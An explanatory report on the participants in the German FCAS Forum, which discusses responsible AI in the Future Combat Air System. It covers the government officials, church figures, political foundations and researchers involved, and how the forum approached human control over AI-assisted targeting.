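# Who takes part in the FCAS Forum: officials, churches, foundations, academics and industry

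## What the FCAS Forum is and how people come to take part

The FCAS Forum is a German discussion group on the responsible use of artificial intelligence and other new technologies in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned European system for air warfare. Two organisations set it up in 2019 and convene it: Airbus Defence and Space, the aircraft maker's defence division, and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German applied research institute for communication, information processing and ergonomics that does much defence work. The forum brings their engineers together with officials, officers, academics, theologians, foundation staff and a novelist. Because Airbus hoped to build the system under discussion, the weight of the group's conclusions depends a good deal on who was invited.

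### The combat air system and its state in late 2026

France and Germany began FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. In their founding text, Keisinger and Koch, who run the forum for Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE respectively, describe the system as a crewed fighter, drones that fly beside it to protect and support the pilots, and an "air combat cloud", a data network that passes information among them in real time. It was to gradually replace the Eurofighter and the French Rafale from 2040. In June 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron gave up the joint fighter because Airbus and its French counterpart Dassault could not agree on who would control the work (Rinke 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). The network may continue under the FCAS name. A German official called it the "actual core of FCAS" and said that it would continue as a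 European system, according to Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*. Germany has not yet chosen another aircraft. Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, writes that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, wants to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join GCAP, the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, or start a new European project with Spain and possibly Sweden.

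### From Bad Aibling to the public launch

Keisinger and Koch trace the forum to the early technical work that Airbus and Fraunhofer did together on FCAS. That work led to the idea of using engineering design methods to put ethical and legal principles into practice. This meant deciding which principles apply and then building them into a machine, and they thought the first step needed people besides engineers. The resulting group was called the AG Technikverantwortung, roughly "working group on responsibility for technology". Its task was to work out ethical guidelines based on international law and ensure that they were applied in the technology.

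The group first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, a Bavarian spa town. According to the agenda in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols*, its page of meeting records, Wolfgang Koch, Florian Keisinger and Yvonne Hofstetter presented the idea. Hofstetter, a lawyer, IT entrepreneur and author, does not appear on any later list. In the morning, Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS introduced the system, and a colonel from the defence ministry explained what the customer needed. The afternoon had talks on geopolitics, international law and ethics, and everyone spent the last half hour comparing what they expected of the group.

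It is not entirely clear whose idea it was to involve society. In the founding text, Keisinger and Koch present the forum as a joint initiative of their two organisations. Ellen Ueberschär, the theologian who gave the ethics talk in Bad Aibling, reports that the defence ministry required people from different parts of society to accompany the technology's development. The two accounts are compatible, since a contractor can take the initiative in meeting a customer's demand. But if Ueberschär is right, outsiders were included partly because the state wanted them, and not only out of goodwill on Airbus's part.

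The FCAS Forum launched publicly on 14 May 2020 with an hour-long online panel, which Keisinger and Koch moderated. The six speakers were a general from the defence ministry, the deputy federal commissioner for disarmament, Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS, two security researchers and Ueberschär. At least one trade publication took it for a company event. Janes reported it under the headline "Airbus launches ethics panel for FCAS/SCAF technologies" (SCAF is the French abbreviation), which does not mention Fraunhofer. The Forum's home page, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, links to the Janes report.

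### The terms, and the missing selection procedure

Under the short written terms, members answer only to their conscience. The group intended to meet twice a year, take up specific questions at each meeting, and publish the outcome on its website. Keisinger and Koch do not say whether members are paid. They give the group no vote or veto over the design. Its role is "support and guidance", and any influence it has depends on what the engineers and officials in the room learn from the discussions.

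How a person becomes a member is harder to establish, but Keisinger and Koch name the kinds of institution they had in mind: ministries, public authorities and the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces), along with universities and research institutes in engineering. They call society as a whole the crucial element, and they expected political foundations, universities and think tanks to represent it. In Germany, a political foundation is a publicly funded body for education and policy work that is close to one party but legally separate from it. Keisinger and Koch do not list churches, although theologians and a Catholic bishop came.

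The forum has published no criteria, application route or term of office. Its *Experts panel* page has a short biography and a statement of motivation for each member, but no information about who proposed them. Bruno Fichefeux, the head of FCAS at Airbus, comes closest to giving a criterion in his statement there. He writes that a project of this kind needs representatives of society, particularly people with a more critical perspective. That is a reasonable aim for a manufacturer, but it leaves open who decides which critics to ask. The convenors, who are also the contacts on the home page, probably decide. Keisinger's job at Airbus is to manage the company's campaign for FCAS.

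The meeting lists give some indirect evidence, because they show that when somebody changes jobs, some places in the group stay with the post and others move with the person. Three generals in turn came as the defence ministry's head of FCAS, and when Airbus Defence and Space changed its chief executive in 2021, the new one took over the welcome address. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats, sent four different people over the years. By contrast, Anja Dahlmann, an arms control researcher, moved from one institute to another and stayed in the group, and so did Johannes Winter, who works on AI policy.

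The rule about conscience therefore means different things for different members. A researcher who keeps her seat after changing employer can reasonably claim to speak for herself, but it is harder for a civil servant to do so. Isabel Sarasin of the foreign office, for instance, devotes her statement of motivation on the FCAS Forum's panel page to her ministry's position on autonomous weapons and its reasons for taking part.

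According to the founding text, the group was to expand across national borders "over the medium term", but it expanded very little. A Spanish colonel attended in autumn 2021, a retired American general spoke in 2023, and researchers came from Zurich and Vienna. No French official is on any of the lists, although France was to build and fly the weapon the group discusses.

### The meetings up to March 2023

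The forum held seven meetings up to 31 March 2023. The FCAS Forum's meeting records include participant lists for six of them. The seventh, a digital meeting in April 2020, appears only in a timeline on slides by Koch and Thomas Grohs, the Airbus chief engineer. The table leaves out the launch panel of May 2020 because it was a public event.

| Date | Setting | Names on the list | Main business |
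|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2019 | Bad Aibling | 21 | Introduction to FCAS; geopolitics, law and ethics |
| April 2020 | Digital | No list | Not on the meetings page |
| 1–2 October 2020 | Dinner and working day | 30 | Threats up to 2040; ethics in engineering; human control |
| 30 April 2021 | Morning session | 30 | Airbus engineers' paper on responsible AI; case studies |
| 30 September–1 October 2021 | Dinner and working day | 34, of whom 6 as project experts | UN talks on autonomous weapons; a first scenario |
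| 28 October 2022 | Working day | 25 | Humanitarian law in AI; demonstrator; IEEE 7000 |
| 31 March 2023 | Berlin | 29, plus unnamed members of parliament | Threats up to 2040; demonstrator; IEEE 7000 |

The demonstrator is a simulation, built for the forum, in which a user judges an AI system's suggestions about what an object on the ground is. IEEE 7000 is an engineering standard for taking ethical values into account when designing a system. Both reflect a change in the agenda, as people who had come to discuss principles increasingly commented on a piece of software. The kick-off was mostly lectures, but from April 2021 Airbus, Fraunhofer FKIE and the small software firm Data Machine Intelligence Solutions jointly presented an item on "ethics by design" at every meeting.

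The group managed its two meetings a year in 2020 and 2021. Then almost thirteen months passed before the next one.

### How to read the two records

The FCAS Forum presents its members on a panel page and records attendance in separate meeting lists. The panel page has 16 profiles and also names two defence ministry officers, Brigadier General Markus Schetilin and Jörg Rauber, the colonel from the kick-off. The meeting lists have many more names, and they overlap only partly with the panel page. Helmut Aust, a professor of international law in Berlin, is on five of the six lists but has no profile. Christina Krause of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation has a profile but is on only one list. The lists do not show who is a member and who is a guest, even the one from March 2023, which is headed "Participants FCAS Forum & guests".

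The lists are also probably not strict attendance records. The one for March 2023 ends with a note that several members of parliament "will participate", so somebody wrote it before the meeting and apparently never updated it. Bernhard Krach of Airbus was due to present the engineers' paper in April 2021, and Amelie Stelzner a book on the Bundeswehr and AI in March 2023, but neither is on the list for that day. The lists are probably a good guide to whom the convenors expected, but weaker evidence of who attended.

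Job titles need some care too. Those in the lists are, with exceptions, the titles of the day, so the same person can appear under two employers without any error. The exceptions look like slips in copying:

- Christian Mölling was at the German Council on Foreign Relations, a Berlin think tank, in the lists of 2019, 2020 and 2023. In both 2021 lists he has posts at the European Council on Foreign Relations and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Those are the posts of Ulrike Franke, another member, and the wording is almost the same as in her entry.
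- Isabel Sarasin is deputy head of an arms control unit in the lists of 2022 and 2023, and her profile agrees with that. On the FCAS Forum's home page she heads the foreign office's cyber policy staff. John Reyels, her predecessor in the group, had that title in 2020 and 2021. Whoever updated the page seems to have changed the name and left the title standing.
- "Nicola Baumann", pilot and engineer, is on the list of April 2021, and "Nicola Winter", pilot and engineer, on that of the following autumn. The first name and the unusual pair of professions make it very likely that this is one woman under two surnames. She is no evident relation of Johannes Winter, or of the Theresa Caroline Winter who came for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation in 2023.

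The panel page has a related weakness in that its entries date from different times. Johannes Winter's biography includes his departure from his old post in 2022, but the page still lists Charlotte Fischer as a doctoral student, although she appears as a senior researcher in the list of March 2023. Parts of the home page are older still and show Winter and Dahlmann with their previous employers. These differences don't matter much for establishing who took part, since the names are consistent enough to follow. They matter more for sorting people into groups, where the safest course is to use the list for the meeting in question and check anything odd against the other lists.

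### Whether the forum is still active

In July 2026 the last meeting listed on the FCAS Forum's meetings page was still that of 31 March 2023, and the newest item on its home page was the minutes of that meeting. Neither page had a notice that the group had disbanded. The convenors had promised to publish the outcome of their meetings, so after more than three years they had either stopped meeting or stopped publishing. I would not rule out occasional private sessions, but as a public forum it looks to have gone dormant long before the fighter project did.

 

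The end of the joint fighter makes a revival under the same name less likely. Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, reports that the existing FCAS contracts run out in 2026. Großwald's *France Moves the SCAF Fighter to a New Format* (2026) reports that France has budgeted €2.74 billion for 2027 towards flying a prototype, either alone or in a new framework. Airbus is looking for another aircraft to build. Two days after the news from Berlin, its chief executive, Michael Schoellhorn, who had opened the forum's last listed meeting, was promoting "Team Gen 6" (Space War, *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*). This alliance of Airbus and seven other companies wants to develop a new fighter. Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*, discusses an internal paper in which defence ministry officials suggest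 a joint venture between Airbus and the Swedish manufacturer Saab. The forum's old questions about human control would apply to any of these projects, and to the surviving data network, which Keisinger and Koch had treated as central to the system from the start.

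## Officials from the defence ministry, foreign office, armed forces and intelligence service

Germany's defence ministry, foreign office and Federal Intelligence Service (BND), which gathers intelligence abroad, are on all six participant lists. The air force is on four. Together they sent 21 people, most to only one or two meetings. The table gives their posts as listed by the FCAS Forum.

| Body | Name and post | Listed for |
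|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Jörg Rauber, colonel, FCAS planning | All six |
| | Gerald Funke, general, head of FCAS | 2019, 2020 |
| | Christian Leitges, general, head of FCAS | April and October 2021 |
| | Markus Schetilin, general, head of FCAS | 2022, 2023 |
| | Marco Fey, arms control and new technologies | 2019, 2020, April 2021 |
| | Michael Teichmann, international law | 2019 |
| | Jeannine Drohla, international law | 2020, April 2021 |
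| | Ulrich Pohlmann, security policy, science and society | 2019 |
| | Thomas Silberhorn, parliamentary state secretary | 2020 |
| | Björn Ebersoll, strategic planning | 2023 |
| Foreign office | John Reyels, conventional arms control, later cyber policy | 2019, 2020, April and October 2021 |
| | Susanne Baumann, commissioner for disarmament and arms control | 2020 |
| | Peter Beerwerth, head of the mission to the Conference on Disarmament, Geneva | 2020 |
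| | Albrecht von Wittke, head of conventional arms control | October 2021 |
| | Isabel Sarasin, deputy head of an arms control unit | 2022, 2023 |
| Air force | Ansgar Rieks, general, deputy chief | 2020, April 2021, 2023 |
| | Andreas Delp, general, air force command | October 2021 |
| BND | Bruno Kahl, president | 2020, 2023 |
| | Emmeram Weis, leadership staff | 2019, 2020 |
| | Christof Wachter | April and October 2021 |
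| | Daniel Klatz, planning unit | 2022, 2023 |
| Spanish defence ministry | Luis Villar, colonel, head of Spain's FCAS project office | October 2021 |

Officials could attend often without being members. The FCAS Forum's joint newspaper article of November 2020, *Ethics of defence*, lists 18 members, of whom only Funke and Reyels were government officials. Rauber, who attended as often as any other official, is not on the list, and neither is anyone from the BND. Members contribute free of charge, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's press release for the 2020 launch. Being unpaid means little for a serving general, whose ministry is paying for the aircraft.

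### The defence ministry as the customer

The defence ministry took part in the forum because it was going to buy the system. In a statement that Aviation & Defence Universe (2020) reprinted, Funke calls the ministry "one of the customers for the FCAS". A customer on this scale writes requirements, pays for development and decides whether to accept the result. The ministry, unlike the theologians or the think tanks, could therefore make an ethical principle binding on Airbus.

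One such principle, in Funke's statement, is that the ministry would reject any technical concept that let a system authorise a person's death "solely on the basis of the logic of an algorithm". His successor, Leitges, insists in *Statement German MoD* that human decision-making must be "solely accountable for weapons deployment", and then asks how people can put this into practice, with what tools and with what limits on the technology. The two generals probably meant the same thing, but their wordings rule out different designs. Funke's excludes a machine that makes the decision to kill, while Leitges's, read literally, would allow a machine to do nearly all the work of selecting a target as long as a human answered for the result.

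Both men describe the ministry as an equal participant in the debate. It may have been an equal in the discussion, but it hardly was in the project, because it can write specifications. Leitges wants to deal with ethical and legal issues early to give "hints to the technical development process", a phrase that understates this power. Some phrases are identical in the two statements, including the thanks to Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE for "proactively initiating a broad discourse", so both men seem to have been speaking for the office.

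The ministry was also closer to one of the convenors, Fraunhofer FKIE, than the lists show. *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (Koch and Grohs, 2023) includes a timeline in which Fraunhofer FKIE informally represents the ministry in debates about armed drones from 2014 onwards. It also lists an event on AI and the military in January 2019, eight months before Bad Aibling, with the two ministries and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens. This early involvement may be why FlightGlobal described the forum as a German state initiative of 2019 that Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE joined in May 2020. That order is wrong, since both were at the first meeting, but the state played a larger part in starting the forum than the Janes headline about an Airbus panel implies.

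At the meetings, the heads of FCAS mostly reported on the programme. When Leitges attended in October 2021, the group learned that the Bundestag had approved the budget for the next phase, but that the industry contracts, including intellectual property rights, were still under negotiation. A joint study had started with ten possible system architectures and was narrowing them to two or three, according to the minutes from the FCAS Forum (2021). The group hoped to influence the design, so it was useful to learn how much was still undecided.

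The ministry's lawyer, Drohla, and its arms control specialist, Fey, are not on any participant list after April 2021, which is about when the legal questions became concrete. Teichmann, and later Drohla, worked on international law and the legal basis for Bundeswehr operations. In October 2021 participants argued over what an operator should do when an AI system identifies a target with 70 or 80 per cent confidence. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, the legal answer is that rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force, never set a percentage, and that the person who acts is legally responsible. Somebody proposed inviting legal advisers from the armed forces with operational experience, but neither of the later lists includes one. A year later Tassilo Singer of the consultancy Capgemini was the speaker when the group discussed how to transfer humanitarian law, the law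 that governs conduct in war, into AI. The list for that day has no ministry lawyer and is the only one without the law professor Helmut Aust.

### Why arms control diplomats came

Germany negotiates about autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts certain weapons. Its diplomats argue there for human control, so they have an interest in whether their own country's largest armaments project will respect it. On the FCAS Forum's panel page, Sarasin similarly explains that the foreign office wants common global standards for autonomous functions in weapons and thinks that developing them requires exchange with everyone relevant. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) records a participant's remark in April 2021 that a paper by Airbus engineers took up important points from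 the German position in Geneva.

The most senior officials came in October 2020. Silberhorn, a member of parliament serving as a junior defence minister, and Baumann, the government's commissioner for disarmament, spoke at the dinner. The published minutes cover only the following day, so they do not include what the two told the group. Baumann's deputy, Rüdiger Bohn, had represented the foreign office at the public launch that May.

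October 2021 is much better documented. Von Wittke, Leitges and Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich were scheduled to report on the UN talks. By the end of 2019 the treaty's 125 member states had endorsed eleven guiding principles by consensus, including human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Progress towards actual rules was slower because some delegations wanted no further regulation, others wanted a legally binding ban, and either side can block the other in a body that decides by consensus.

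The compromise under discussion was France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021). According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, it takes a two-tier approach. States would commit not to develop or use lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command. They could have other lethal weapons with autonomous functions under conditions including compliance with international law, sufficient human control, and safeguards for safety and security.

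The second tier matters far more to FCAS than the ban. Few armed forces would want a weapon that nobody commands, so they would lose little by giving it up, and the ban would not cover a crewed fighter directing its own drones anyway. The second tier depends on how much control counts as "sufficient". The diplomats had not agreed on this in Geneva, so they could not give the engineers an answer. The discussion that followed left questions open, including how to divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the operator.

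### The air force

The minutes rarely name speakers in discussion, but some remarks clearly come from military practice. In April 2021 the demonstrator's first scenario gave the user 30 seconds to decide about a target. Somebody objected that this was very unrealistic because a pilot usually has three to five seconds. Rieks and the pilot Nicola Baumann are both on that day's list of participants, and either could have made the remark. The reply was that the system's design should give the operator more time, for instance by supplying information earlier.

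The air force also helped to justify the scenario. Participants heard in October 2021 that, in its view, recognising the target without AI would be hopeless. Not everyone was content with this premise, and one suggestion for further work was to explain why AI was chosen and what the capability would look like without it.

Rieks was the most visible officer in the forum's public work. He wrote a newspaper article with Koch and the novelist Nora Bossong, which the FCAS Forum includes in its *Articles & Interviews*. He gives the fullest account of his views in *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, a 2024 joint interview with Koch in Ethics and Armed Forces. Rieks had retired by then. He argues that precise weapons and a better picture of the situation make it easier to meet ethical criteria, and he wants ethicists to state those criteria clearly enough for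 an engineer to program them. He thinks the machine should work largely by itself, but the person in the cockpit must always be able to overrule it.

Rieks also sees that the operator is in an uncomfortable position, because they can be blamed both for following bad advice from the AI and for ignoring good advice. He proposes that the system indicate how certain it is, and that the armed forces treat the AI's errors as they treat human ones.

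Rieks's definition of autonomy is less convincing. He equates autonomy with 100 per cent automation and says that anything below that always involves a human decision. But the interviewer had just quoted the International Committee of the Red Cross, which looks at whether a weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A system could meet that test while leaving navigation, refuelling and the order to take off to humans, yet Rieks would call it highly automated rather than autonomous. He also wonders whether a measurable algorithm, developed with many experts, might be better than leaving responsibility to "a sometimes volatile single person", which is hard to reconcile with Funke's red line.

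### The BND and the threat analysis of 2020

The BND attended every listed meeting, but nobody from it has a profile on the panel page. Its only documented contribution is an October 2020 talk by Kahl, then its president. In *A strategic threat analysis for 2040*, Kahl expected a more diverse and less safe world, with wars in cities, more actors who are neither clearly state nor private, and friend and foe harder to tell apart. He expected sensors and automation to produce a "glass battlefield" where commanders could see far more than before. He thought China's military focus would remain regional until 2040, but that it might export combat aircraft and air defences to countries bordering NATO.

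On Russia, he judged that the escalation of local and regional conflicts was more likely than a large war between major powers, and that the country's mostly covert methods of influence were becoming more important. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 fit the first judgement better than the second. In March 2023 the group asked the retired American general Ben Hodges for a new analysis. He argued, among other things, that simple new technologies, used in new ways, threaten sophisticated old ones. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) contain no discussion of what this might mean for the very sophisticated aircraft due in 2040.

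Kahl ended by telling policymakers that they would have to develop "European industry solutions with adequate technology and equipment", which the hosts must have welcomed. His talk probably had some effect on the ethical debate too. The joint article published a month later starts from similar expectations about faster and more confusing conflicts, and concludes that a European system would be pointless without a high level of automation. With that settled, the group only had to discuss how to keep humans in charge of the automation.

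According to the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020), participants asked the BND about a Constitutional Court ruling from May 2020 and what stronger protection of press freedom and private communications would mean for the service and for FCAS. The minutes record a brief answer that the law matters particularly for the BND's work abroad and its cooperation with other services.

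### No ethics body from the Bundeswehr

The Bundeswehr has a doctrine on soldiers' consciences, *Innere Führung*, under which a soldier is a citizen in uniform whose obedience has limits. The Zentrum Innere Führung, which is responsible for teaching it, is not on any of the lists. Neither is zebis, a Catholic centre for ethics education in the armed forces, although it publishes the journal that interviewed Rieks and Koch. The regular participants with a Bundeswehr connection were two researchers, Sauer and the theologian Hartwig von Schubert of GIDS, a defence think tank. Neither represented an ethics body.

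Anja Dahlmann comes closest to being an exception. CASSIS's *Bundeswehr der Zukunft* (2023), a notice for a June 2023 panel discussion, describes her as a member of the Bundeswehr's advisory council on Innere Führung, but the forum's lists name her only under her research institutes.

Koch cited Wolf Graf von Baudissin, one of the founders of Innere Führung, in his October 2020 talk, but the forum could have used people who teach the doctrine. In March 2023 the group discussed an anthology with a chapter by two officers, Bodemann and Popp, neither of whom is on any participant list. The chapter, *Innere Führung im Zeitalter der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, warns that people like convenience and that soldiers must not make themselves superfluous as checkers of what AI produces. That is the main danger in a system where an operator confirms a machine's suggestions all day.

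### Spain, France and the Bundestag

Funke was confident in May 2020 that Germany was "well in front" and could prompt discussion in France and Spain, FlightGlobal reported. That October, Reyels advised the group that France would accept guidelines more readily than binding rules, that Germany should not press its own national anxieties on its partners, and that France and Germany should not present Spain with a finished product. He added that building compliance into the design might help exports. Everyone who spoke afterwards wanted France and Spain included, and one participant warned that France would feel left out if it was invited too late.

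The group then decided to wait for an in-person meeting in October 2021, which Villar attended. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, the Spanish position, presumably Villar's, was that Spain had similar discussions but no formal body for them, was particularly interested in the ethics of target recognition, and intended to play a larger part in the forum. Neither of the later lists includes a Spaniard. No French official is on any list. Participants heard that France had "its own procedures and formats", and the Germans could only hope that the two discussions would converge.

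The Bundestag became involved in the forum late, although it has to approve every major payment. Silberhorn is the only member of parliament named on a list, and he represented the ministry. In October 2021, with a new government on the way, participants considered bringing in "some new people from the Berlin scene". Members of parliament working on defence, foreign affairs and disarmament were expected in March 2023, but the list gives no names or parties. The minutes do not mention them, so it is unclear whether any attended.

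## Churches, political foundations, think tanks and universities

Few of the participants from outside government and industry officially represented an organisation. One bishop came as a representative of his church and a handful of foundation staff came on behalf of their employers, but most of the others were researchers, theologians and writers who could give their own views. As a group, they attended more regularly than the officials. Ellen Ueberschär, Frank Sauer and Ulrike Franke are on all six participant lists, and seven others are on five.

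### The Catholic military bishop

Franz-Josef Overbeck is Bishop of Essen and Catholic Military Bishop, who leads the Catholic chaplains in the Bundeswehr. He appears on only one list, from October 2020, when he gave a half-hour lecture. He begins the lecture, *Constructive conflict culture*, by admitting that he is an expert neither in air combat systems nor in the ethical questions they raise. He spends much of it defending conflict, which he thinks can expose errors and lead to better arrangements if people deal with it honestly.

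Overbeck bases his argument about weapons on how people make moral judgements. General norms do not settle a case by themselves, because somebody has to know the situation and work out which norm fits it. Soldiers often do this under great uncertainty and may find out afterwards that they judged wrongly. He therefore argues that killing a person can never be legitimate unless a human being takes responsibility for it under moral and legal standards that others can check. Nobody would have to answer for a war crime committed with a fully automatic weapon.

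He concedes that unmanned systems spare the lives of one's own soldiers, which carries "considerable ethical weight", although commanders must balance this against the safety of civilians. He also reports the argument that robots might keep force to the necessary minimum better than people do. He leaves aside the separate question of whether such weapons can be justified at all.

The forum could easily agree with Overbeck about fully automatic weapons, since the defence ministry had already ruled them out. His worry about decision aids is a bigger problem for FCAS, which was to consist largely of such aids. He says that when machines take over important subtasks before the decision, the human's place in the chain of responsibility becomes unclear. His account of judgement also raises a problem for the engineers' plans. That afternoon Koch described a Fraunhofer FKIE drone project that had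 built rules of engagement into the software. If Overbeck is right, software that follows every rule perfectly still cannot tell whether a rule suits the case.

In the discussion, somebody asked whether algorithms could have virtues, as people do. The answer recorded in the FCAS Forum's minutes is no. Overbeck later gave a joint interview with General Rieks to the defence journal Wehrtechnik. Rieks is a member of the Central Committee of German Catholics and of the lay council attached to the military bishop.

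### Protestant theologians without a church mandate

At the public launch, Janes (2020) reported that the 17-member panel included religious experts and would last as long as the FCAS programme. Ueberschär was the only theologian on any participant list up to then, and her full-time job was in politics. No delegate of the Protestant Church in Germany (EKD), the federation of the country's regional Protestant churches, appears on any list.

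Ueberschär became a pastor in 2004, sat in the EKD's synod, its parliament, from 2003 to 2009, and ran the Protestant Church Congress, a large lay gathering, from 2006 to 2017. *Von Friedensethik, politischen Dilemmata und menschlicher Würde* sets out her position and was probably written for the talk she gave in Bad Aibling. Part of the paper is a critique of the forum itself, but she also questions the aircraft. She asks whether it makes sense to tie up billions in a project that might become the "Berlin airport" of the Franco-German arms industry, too ambitious and out of date before it starts, when the climate crisis is the larger threat. She weighs this against the growing number of autocracies and Poland and Lithuania's claim to the same security as the rest of Europe, but does not decide between the two. The joint fighter did fail before it flew, though not because its technology was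 out of date.

Ueberschär's ethical argument rests on human dignity, which she thinks survives in a liberal society only if people act responsibly. She draws on Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a theologian whom the Nazis murdered in 1945, to explain what acting responsibly means at work. Bonhoeffer wrote that a doctor has duties to the patient and to medical science, but must also be ready to oppose medical science publicly if it threatens human beings. Ueberschär applies this to engineers and points to the nuclear physicists who spoke out against nuclear arms in 1957.

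She concludes that ethics built into algorithms is welcome but insufficient, so nobody should deploy the technology until meaningful human control is guaranteed in every process. She also concludes that governments must outlaw lethal autonomous weapons before the public will accept military AI for logistics, situational awareness and other tasks outside the selection and engagement of targets. The forum's ethical AI demonstrator is very close to the boundary between such tasks and targeting. Recognising an air defence vehicle adds to situational awareness, but in the demonstrator's scenario the purpose of finding the vehicle is to attack it.

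Hartwig von Schubert was a military chaplain at the Bundeswehr's staff college in Hamburg until October 2019, so he had left church office before his name appeared among the members in November 2020. He is also on the four lists from April 2021. On the FCAS Forum's panel page he describes a "realistic peace ethic" that balances love of one's enemy with force to uphold the law. He doubts that AI calls for a new ethics and thinks the task is to stop excitement about technology from creating areas without law or morality.

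The group was slow to examine what it meant by ethics. In October 2021 one participant wanted common definitions, and another asked exactly what the ethical challenge in the demonstrator's scenario was. A year later, with the first version of the software running, the members agreed to hold a workshop "to sharpen the concept of ethics", according to the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022). It took place on 13 January 2023 at what the minutes call the "Evangelical Church Office" in Berlin. The timeline by Koch and Grohs has von Schubert's name beside the workshop, so he probably led it. It gives the place as "EKA", a common abbreviation for the Evangelisches Kirchenamt für die Bundeswehr, the head office of the Protestant military chaplains, so the host was probably the chaplaincy and not the EKD. The workshop's results were on the agenda in March 2023, but the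 minutes do not record them.

### Political foundations

Three of the German political foundations are on the lists. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats (CDU), appears most often. Nils Wörmer, the head of its international and security office, is on the lists from October 2020 to October 2021, and his colleague Paruvana Ludszuweit joined him for the last of these meetings. Ferdinand Gehringer followed in 2022 and Christina Krause, a head of department, in 2023. Krause says she joined to contribute what the foundation learns about conflicts through its more than 110 offices worldwide. Giorgio Franceschini, a foreign and security policy specialist, attended for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, from October 2021. Theresa Caroline Winter of the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the liberal Free Democrats, is on the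 2023 list only.

Every participant list describes Ellen Ueberschär only as a theologian, although she was president of the Greens' Heinrich Böll Foundation. A count based on the lists would therefore include one church voice too many and one political voice too few. Her profile on the panel page does not mention the foundation either. The forum or Ueberschär herself may have preferred this, given the rule that members answer only to their conscience. She shared the presidency with Barbara Unmüßig from July 2017 and was responsible for foreign and security policy, according to the foundation's *Dr. Ellen Ueberschär*. *Ellen Ueberschär*, a 2021 conference profile from Progressive Governance, still lists her in that post and adds digitalisation to her duties. She later joined the board of the Stephanus-Stiftung, a Protestant welfare organisation.

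In December 2021 Ueberschär's foundation, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, published an essay about the forum and its demonstrator on its Israel site. The essay quotes her on the integrity of the human person. It also argues that fully automated weapons on unmanned aircraft "may well be justifiable, even necessary in certain situations", which is hard to reconcile with her condition of human control in every process. It ends with a wish for guidance by the spirit of Konrad Adenauer, a Christian Democrat, which is unusual on a Green website.

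The lists do not include the Friedrich Ebert Foundation (close to the Social Democrats), the Hanns Seidel Foundation (close to the CSU, the CDU's Bavarian sister party), the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation (the Left) or the Desiderius Erasmus Foundation (the AfD). It is unclear whether the convenors invited any of them. The Ebert Foundation's absence is the most surprising, since the Social Democrats were in government at the time of every listed meeting and held the defence ministry during the last two. The Left's foundation would probably have raised the most fundamental objections to the project.

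The Konrad Adenauer Foundation produced the largest publication connected with the forum, *Bundeswehr of the Future*. The idea for the book came up in October 2021, and it appeared in January 2023. Seven of its 38 contributors are on the forum's lists: von Schubert, Sauer, Koch, Keisinger, Rieks, the novelist Nora Bossong and Airbus's Michael Schoellhorn. Sauer argues in the book that Germany needs a national guideline on autonomy in weapons and that having one would not put the country at a military disadvantage. Contributors who are not on the forum's lists include Veronika Bock, the director of zebis, and the philosopher Markus Gabriel. The choice of politicians was less balanced, as all four sitting members of the Bundestag among the contributors belong to the CDU or CSU.

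### Researchers from think tanks and universities

The table lists the ten researchers from think tanks and universities, with the reasons for joining that some of them give on the FCAS Forum's panel page.

| Name | Institution and field | Listed for | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulrike Franke | European Council on Foreign Relations; drones and AI in warfare | All six | To weigh the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies |
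| Frank Sauer | Bundeswehr University Munich; arms control and military AI | All six | To use technology fully while keeping human control |
| Christian Mölling | German Council on Foreign Relations; defence and its industry | All but 2022 | To mediate between ethical, political, military and industrial aims |
| Helmut Aust | Free University of Berlin; international law | All but 2022 | No profile |
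| Anja Dahlmann | German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), later IFSH, a Hamburg peace research institute; autonomous weapons | All but 2019 | Interest in how people exercise control over weapons |
| Sophie-Charlotte Fischer | ETH Zurich; governance of AI | All but 2019 | To identify risks early and counteract them |
| Armin B. Cremers | International Center for Information Technology, Bonn; computer science | 2020, April and October 2021, 2022 | No profile |
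| Ulrich Kühn | IFSH; arms control and new technologies | 2019, April 2021 | No profile |
| Sarah Spiekermann | Vienna University of Economics and Business; information systems | 2020, April 2021 | No profile |
| Ulrich Menzel | Technical University of Braunschweig; international relations | 2019 | No profile |

Seven of the ten work on security policy, arms control or international relations. Several also knew each other from elsewhere. Franke and Sauer appear on the same security podcast, and von Schubert lectured at the Hamburg institute where Kühn worked and to which Dahlmann moved. The German field is small, so these ties need not mean that the convenors chose a clique. The group had no academic philosopher and no psychologist, although much of its discussion was about moral judgement and people who trust machines too much. In October 2021 a participant said that computer scientists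 should not be left alone with these questions and asked for other ways of thinking, including philosophy.

None of the stated reasons includes doubt about whether Europe should build the system. Mölling calls it the crucial armaments project for Europe in this century, but adds that it can defend European values only if it is compatible with them. Dahlmann's interest is narrower and easier to check against the design. In April 2021 a participant suggested that the group look at the work of the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, which had examined scenarios in more depth. SWP coordinated that panel, so the participant may well have been Dahlmann.

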